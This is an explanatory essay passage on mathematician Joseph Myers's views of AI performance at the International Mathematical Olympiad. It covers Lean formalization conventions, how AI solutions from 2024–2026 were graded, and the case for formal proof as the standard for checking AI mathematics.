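Myers suggested another possibility two days after the announcement. Language models can sometimes do better if they first produce extra text, even meaningless filler, because this gives them more computation before they answer. AlphaProof might have learned to insert harmless but useless steps for the same reason. If so, those steps would show where it needed more computation, and would be worth studying. Myers acknowledged not knowing how this effect would interact with AlphaProof's kind of search. One test would be whether the useless steps tend to come just before the difficult ones, which Lacker's explanation gives no reason to expect.

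### Problem 5 and separate definitions

DeepMind did not have a Lean statement of Problem 5, about Turbo the snail, ready for AlphaProof on the day it received the problems. Myers, who knew of this from at least one talk, attributed the delay to the company's practice of fitting everything into a single theorem.

Suppose a problem calls a number "nice" if it is one more than a square, and asks for a proof that nice numbers are positive. With a separate definition, the Lean version could be:

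```
def Nice (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k ^ 2 + 1
theorem result (n : ℕ) (h : Nice n) : 0 < n := sorry
```

In the single-theorem style, the definition becomes one of the theorem's assumptions:

```
theorem result (Nice : ℕ → Prop)
    (hNice : ∀ n, Nice n ↔ ∃ k, n = k ^ 2 + 1)
    (n : ℕ) (h : Nice n) : 0 < n := sorry
```

This makes little difference for nice numbers, but Turbo's problem needs a grid, an arrangement of monsters, a path, and a strategy that can depend on what Turbo has met so far. Myers thought the problem was quite straightforward to state with separate definitions. They suggested that even someone who had to produce a single theorem should probably write the definitions first and then remove them one at a time.

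They also thought separate definitions were closer to ordinary mathematics, where people often define something new and then prove results about it. If an AI works better with a single theorem, it can rewrite the problem that way, as long as it proves that the two versions are equivalent.

Myers was judging DeepMind's process from outside, and there may have been other reasons for the delay. One of the Lean experts who helped DeepMind said in Wieser's thread that combinatorics problems are very hard for people to formalize. The delay can't explain both zeros, because AlphaProof also failed on Problem 3, which Myers considered easy to state under any conventions.

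Myers's own Lean solutions give some idea of how hard the two problems were. They posted their statement of Problem 5 in September 2024 and submitted a full solution to mathlib on 6 November, having found no mistakes in the statement. The solution was longer than any IMO solution then in mathlib's archive or in Compfiles, and it depended on other additions to the library. Their solution to Problem 3 followed on 1 December and was longer still. The length partly reflects gaps in mathlib and Myers's writing style, but a system that searches for a proof one tactic at a time is likely to struggle more with a long proof.

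### AlphaGeometry as a tool for AlphaProof

The AlphaGeometry 2 paper, published in February 2025, acknowledged that the system's language could not express inequalities, non-linear equations or a variable number of points, and that the researchers would have to address this to fully "solve geometry". Myers doubted that extending the language was the best approach. He thought that however much the developers added, some future problem would surely link geometry to an idea they had not covered. He cited the last problems of the 2002, 2006 and 2020 Olympiads, which mix geometry with combinatorics.

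They proposed in Wieser's thread that AlphaProof should instead call AlphaGeometry whenever all or part of a problem was geometry. Lean users already work this way with tactics, combining several narrow ones instead of extending one to cover every similar case. AlphaProof would then have to identify which parts of a problem were geometry. In 2024 people had in effect made that decision by translating Problem 4 into AlphaGeometry's language.

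## How did Myers judge later claims of gold-medal performance?

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had written three of their four solutions in Lean. The best-known results of 2025 were in prose, so they depended much more on who marked them. On 28 June 2025, about two weeks before the contest, Myers had described in Jiang's thread how AI solutions should be marked. He said that the coordinators who mark a problem for the human contestants should also mark the AI's solution, instead of the developers marking their own work. He added that an AI that makes several attempts should itself choose which one to submit, and that coordinators should not have to read more than a person could have written.

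An AI's score can depend heavily on who chooses which attempt to submit. Suppose an AI solves each problem on 3% of its attempts and otherwise scores nothing. With one attempt per problem, it would average about 1.3 points out of 42. Now suppose it makes 100 independent attempts at each problem, and a mathematician on the team submits the best one. The chance that at least one of the 100 is correct is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so the average score rises to about 40. Most of that gain comes from the mathematician. If the AI had to choose and couldn't tell its correct proofs from its incorrect ones, it would still average about 1.3 points. If it could tell them apart, the 40 would be a fair score, since checking your own work is part of solving a problem.

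Myers argued that the same mark scheme should apply to people and AI, a point he also made about MathArena. He wrote that because the IMO's schemes aren't public, developers who wanted a proper assessment should have asked the organisers "some time ago" to have coordinators mark the AI scripts after the human ones.

Kevin Buzzard agreed. He was also nervous about July because nobody knew who would enter or who would keep quiet about a bad score, and because a lot of money might depend on his opinion of whether an AI had met the IMO Grand Challenge.

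### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that an experimental language model worked under the contestants' rules and time limits, without tools or internet access. It solved every problem but the sixth, for 35 points. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and decided the scores by "unanimous consensus", according to Wei's posts, quoted in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*.

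Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems, also with solutions written in prose, in Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). In a statement quoted in Thaman's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), IMO President Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and said that IMO graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

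Google DeepMind came closer to what Myers had asked for, because IMO coordinators marked its work. OpenAI's graders could surely follow an olympiad proof, but they were not that year's coordinators. The choice of graders may not have changed OpenAI's score. OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and none on the sixth, so there was no partial credit to argue about, and it published its proofs.

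Readers disagreed about how clear those proofs were. One reader, commenting under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, went through Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected each to score 7, although much of the answer to Problem 4 went in circles. A participant in Jiang's thread could not understand the proofs at all and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Coordinators who have just read a hundred human scripts on the same problem are better placed to settle this than three medallists who come to it fresh.

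Not everyone accepted that any AI result was official. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from going through channels that the IMO has endorsed. *A brief perspective*, written by a coordinator, described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be evaluated on the spot. Neither named a company. Dolinar's confirmation suggests that Google DeepMind had more than an informal evaluation at the party, but it's unclear how closely the coordinators followed their usual procedure.

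Nobody outside the companies could check how either AI had reached its solutions. In the closing-day statement, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company had used and whether people had helped. He added that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. That is true, but the mathematician in the calculation above also hands in correct proofs, so correctness doesn't show whether a company followed Myers's rule about choosing between attempts. The public had only the companies' word for that. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the competition.

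Even with perfect marking, it would have been unclear what the scores meant. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Myers thought medal thresholds "rather arbitrary in scientific terms". Buzzard rejected any suggestion that the Grand Challenge had been met, because its whole purpose was to require proof assistants and open-source methods.

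### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

Myers responded in Jiang's thread on 19 July, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. They said they could not speak for the IMO or its Board and had not had a chance to discuss the matter with Dolinar. But they had talked to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General, at the closing party, and van Huffel was happy for them to report that the Jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the IMO, when attention should be on the contestants. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

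Myers added that they didn't think OpenAI was one of the companies that had agreed to cooperate with the IMO, or that any of its 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's scripts. The second point fits OpenAI's own account of its three graders.

OpenAI's Noam Brown said on X that an organiser had asked the company to hold its announcement until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) preserves another post, in which Brown wrote that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to offer a Lean version of the contest. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that nobody approached it about a prose version.

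Both accounts may well be right. One organiser could have asked OpenAI to wait for the ceremony, while most coordinators would have preferred a week's wait. By the coordinators' standard, Google DeepMind also announced too early, though it got much of the credit for being courteous. Myers thanked the AI company Harmonic for waiting until 28 July. Myers had predicted in June that companies in a hurry would announce while the people best able to comment were at the IMO or travelling home from Australia.

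Myers saw the episode as typical of AI companies, arguing that they feel entitled to take whatever they can get. As an example from the contest, Myers said that AI scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, had apparently put so much load on the coordinators' score-entry system that the organisers had to take down the public scoreboard. Myers did not say whose scrapers they were. Myers also objected to companies training on whatever they can download or scan, regardless of what the rights holders think, but did not dispute in the thread that OpenAI's proofs were correct.

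### Did the Lean entrants share a problem statement?

When Myers published Lean versions of the 2025 problems on 16 July, they wrote that if several AIs reported formal-to-formal results without a common version, the developers would have "earned criticism" for making the results hard to compare. The common version could be someone else's, as long as it followed conventions agreed in public beforehand. Harmonic and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, each wrote their own version instead of using a common one.

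ByteDance's research team, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported that its Seed Prover had earned an "IMO-certified" 30 points after three days. It scored 2 on the first problem, 7 on each of the next four and 0 on the last. It later completed Problem 1 with a longer search. The 2 points are odd, since Myers had favoured Lean partly because it does away with partial credit. If each problem could score only 0 or 7, Seed Prover would have had 28, the same as Google DeepMind's systems in 2024.

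The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs, a language model that suggests intermediate results, and a separate geometry solver. The system solved five problems. In Meiburg's *Harmonic* (2025), a Zulip thread about the company's livestreamed announcement, Myers asked whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode, since the statements in the video already contained the answers. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed each answer, and that the Lean prover had received the answer but none of the reasoning. If so, the system as a whole worked in standard mode, much like AlphaProof with Gemini's guesses. Achim had nothing more to share about how the system that proposed the answers worked.

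Myers also asked what Harmonic had done to agree on a common Lean version. Achim answered that there had been no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean statements, and suggested that the IMO organise this the following year. Myers believed the IMO had been ready to do so that year. At the start of the contest, the Chief Coordinator had asked him about providing Lean versions, a few days before the organisers concluded that all the AIs wanted only English. Brown's story of an emailed offer also suggests that the IMO was ready. But Buzzard had written to the organisers well before the contest to suggest an official translation and got no reply. Either way, Harmonic and ByteDance could have used the version Myers posted, or at least reported how their systems did on it.

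Problem 4 shows how much two statements of the same problem can differ. It concerns a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. Myers's version takes the first three entries from a list of divisors and adds them. Harmonic's version picks out each entry by its position, using an operation that returns a default value if there is no entry there. Myers's conventions had not warned against such operations in a problem statement because it had never occurred to Myers that anyone would want to use one there.

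The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 also raised concerns because Harmonic's system had used `native_decide`, a command that settles a question by compiling and running a program. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler being correct, as well as on the kernel. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, read the uses and thought they were correct, but found it "scary" that two of them relied on default values after run-time errors. Achim defended the command as very powerful and said Harmonic could switch it off with little loss of performance.

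Under Myers's strict standard, a Lean proof that a person has to review, as Morrison did, is an informal solution. Myers compared `native_decide` to `sorry`, saying that both are reasonable while working on a proof but should not be in the finished version. Myers applied the same rule to AlphaGeometry's 2024 proof because it depended on checking a diagram for information about angles. The distinction matters because the case for Lean is that nobody has to trust the solver.

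### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, with the exams on 15 and 16 July. On 22 July two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 (GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*). Only seven of the 666 contestants achieved that score. Xiaohongshu, the social media company known as RedNote in English, intends to make its model open source (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

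The arrangements seem to have been more orderly than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. These arrangements match much of what Myers had asked for in June 2025, apart from how a system chooses between its attempts.

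The announcements came two days after the date Chen gives for the end of the IMO, though coordinators had wanted a week's delay in 2025. Relations with OpenAI had evidently recovered by then. IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* names the company as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. GMA News does not report who marked them, so by Myers's standards these scores are weaker evidence than the two graded by the IMO. They still suggest that full marks were no longer unusual, and an olympiad paper can't distinguish between systems that all get full marks.

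### Could AI solve open problems?

Two years earlier, a journalist had asked Myers when AI might be able to tackle the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a prize of a million dollars. In Wieser's thread on 26 July 2024, Myers wrote that it would be interesting to try AI on unsolved problems with elementary statements, mainly to see which known facts about a problem it rediscovered. Myers did not think AI was likely to solve any "at present", but allowed that a list of 1,000 such problems probably included a few with a simple solution that people had missed.

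"At present" meant July 2024, so later successes don't prove Myers wrong, but the situation soon changed. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before, so this was far from an overlooked problem with an easy solution.

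Myers had also doubted that olympiad skill would transfer neatly to research. In July 2025 they pointed out that a mathematician who needs a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a larger one, often doesn't know exactly what it should say. The mathematician revises both the lemma and the larger argument until the lemma can be proved and the argument can use it. An IMO problem, by contrast, has a fixed statement. The local smoothing conjecture did too, but a proof of that size must need many intermediate results that nobody had stated in advance, so the AI presumably had to do some of this revision as well.

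The proofs don't show how often the same systems failed. In July 2025, Myers had asked Harmonic to commit to listing every problem its AI had attempted if it ever solved an open one. Andy Jiang found this demand strange and compared it to asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had failed to solve. Myers answered that Harmonic's stated goal was mathematical superintelligence, and that the success rate is extremely relevant to whether a company has achieved it. Solving one problem out of three attempted is a very different result from solving one out of a thousand, even if the published proof is identical.

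### Is formal proof the gold standard?

Myers argued on 30 March 2025 that formal proofs should "definitely be the gold standard" for assessing how well AI can prove theorems. The language models of the time produced mathematics that looked plausible, and often guessed the right answer, but had fatal errors in the details. Myers described a ChatGPT model's attempt at the easiest problem on a paper for 14-year-olds in van Doorn's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a thread about models averaging under 2 points out of 42 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The model answered that two-digit numbers can contain only the digits 0 and 1, and kept this claim when told it was wrong.

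Less than four months after Myers's March post, the two prose scores of 35 showed that AI did not need to write in Lean to do well at the IMO. Myers had allowed for this possibility, saying that prose solutions would be "of some interest" if they were good enough for full marks and short enough for a person to verify. They were more worried about research. If an AI claims to have solved an open problem in ten thousand pages, they argued, people cannot be expected to look for the mistake, so a serious research AI would have to verify its work formally as it worked. A record of reliable proofs would not remove that need, because the next version of the AI might be less reliable.

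The results of 2026 support Myers's views on checking proofs more than his views on how AI would find them. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and had formalized it in Lean by the next day. If those dates reflect the order of the work, the complete formal proof came after the discovery, although the models may have checked parts of it along the way. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, also came with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers found simpler proofs within days. People evidently understood the argument well enough to improve on it, and Lean was not their only reason to believe it.

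*Asking the Right Question* (2026) admits too little understanding of OpenAI's geometry construction to comment on the mathematics, and argues that expert review will not keep up as AI arguments become harder to follow. With Lean, people would only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Myers's experience with olympiad problems suggests that this check is harder than it sounds, and a conjecture in analysis may depend on many more definitions than an olympiad problem does.

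Mathematicians also want more than correctness from a formal proof. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread about proofs written by AI, Myers compared building mathlib to programming, where the people who write a program also build a shared understanding of why it works the way it does. Mathlib's contributors learn which definitions make later proofs awkward, and change them. Myers worried about losing this understanding if AI wrote formal mathematics on a large scale. An AI might produce 1,000 proofs from a badly chosen definition and tidy up each one without pointing out that the same inconvenience kept coming up.
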